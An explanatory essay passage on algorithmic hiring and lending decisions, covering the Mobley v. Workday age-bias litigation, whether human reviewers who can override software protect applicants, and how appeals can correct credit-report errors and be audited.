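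Preliminary certification is a weak predictor of who will win. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the legal standard is low at this stage and that employers usually ask the court to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence.

Employers could give Workday's recommendations as much or as little weight as they liked. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Judge Rita Lin held that the applicants could still try to prove together that the system has a disparate impact. So managers' ability to overrule the software didn't defeat the claim at this stage.

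Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Judge Lin disagreed, according to HR Dive. In June she granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss but let claims under California law go ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In the latest development listed on Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused on July 6, 2026, to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

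### Does a reviewer with the power to override protect applicants?

A reviewer's power to overrule the software protects applicants only if the reviewer uses it in their favor. Many of these rules assume that having the power is enough to make applicants safer. Participants in Wilson and co-authors' experiment mostly copied a biased AI instead of correcting it. Mortgage lenders did depart from their software, but in ways that favored white applicants, though differences in finances explain much of that gap. The FHA's requirement for human review had probably kept out people who would have repaid.

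A duty to review every decision is riskier for applicants than a right to appeal, because the reviewer can turn an acceptance into a rejection. Someone who hears only appeals from rejected applicants can make low-side overrides but not high-side ones, so no borrower ends up worse off by appealing. In hiring, if the number of places is fixed, another applicant may lose the job when an appeal succeeds.

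The best practical reason to allow appeals is that the data may be wrong. Suppose a credit bureau confuses the car buyer with someone of the same name and adds that person's unpaid loan to her report, which lowers her score from 690 to 630. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because it would use the same false record. A reviewer can fix the error by checking whose loan it is, correcting the record and running the score again, none of which requires skill at predicting default. The new score is above the cutoff, so the bank doesn't need an override, but it should log the change in case an officer uses "corrections" to get friends approved.

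Such errors may be common. Stein cites an Oakland counseling center that estimated that at least half of the credit reports its counselors reviewed contained mistakes. People who go to a credit counselor probably have more errors in their reports than most, and many errors make no difference to a loan decision. Stein also points out that people with few resources may never discover a mistake, so a right to appeal will help them less unless the lender shows them the data it used.

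Dignity is another argument for appeals. Someone refused a job or a loan may reasonably want to explain herself to a person who has to listen and can change the result. That opportunity could be valuable even if appeals didn't make decisions more accurate, and its value wouldn't show up in default rates or job tenure. But it is worth little if the reviewer has 30 seconds per file or never changes a decision.

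A firm can check whether its reviewers properly examine appeals by counting how many succeed, and for which groups. A success rate near zero could mean that nearly all the original decisions were correct or that reviewers are upholding them without examining the files. To find out which, the firm could add test files with known errors and see how many its reviewers catch.
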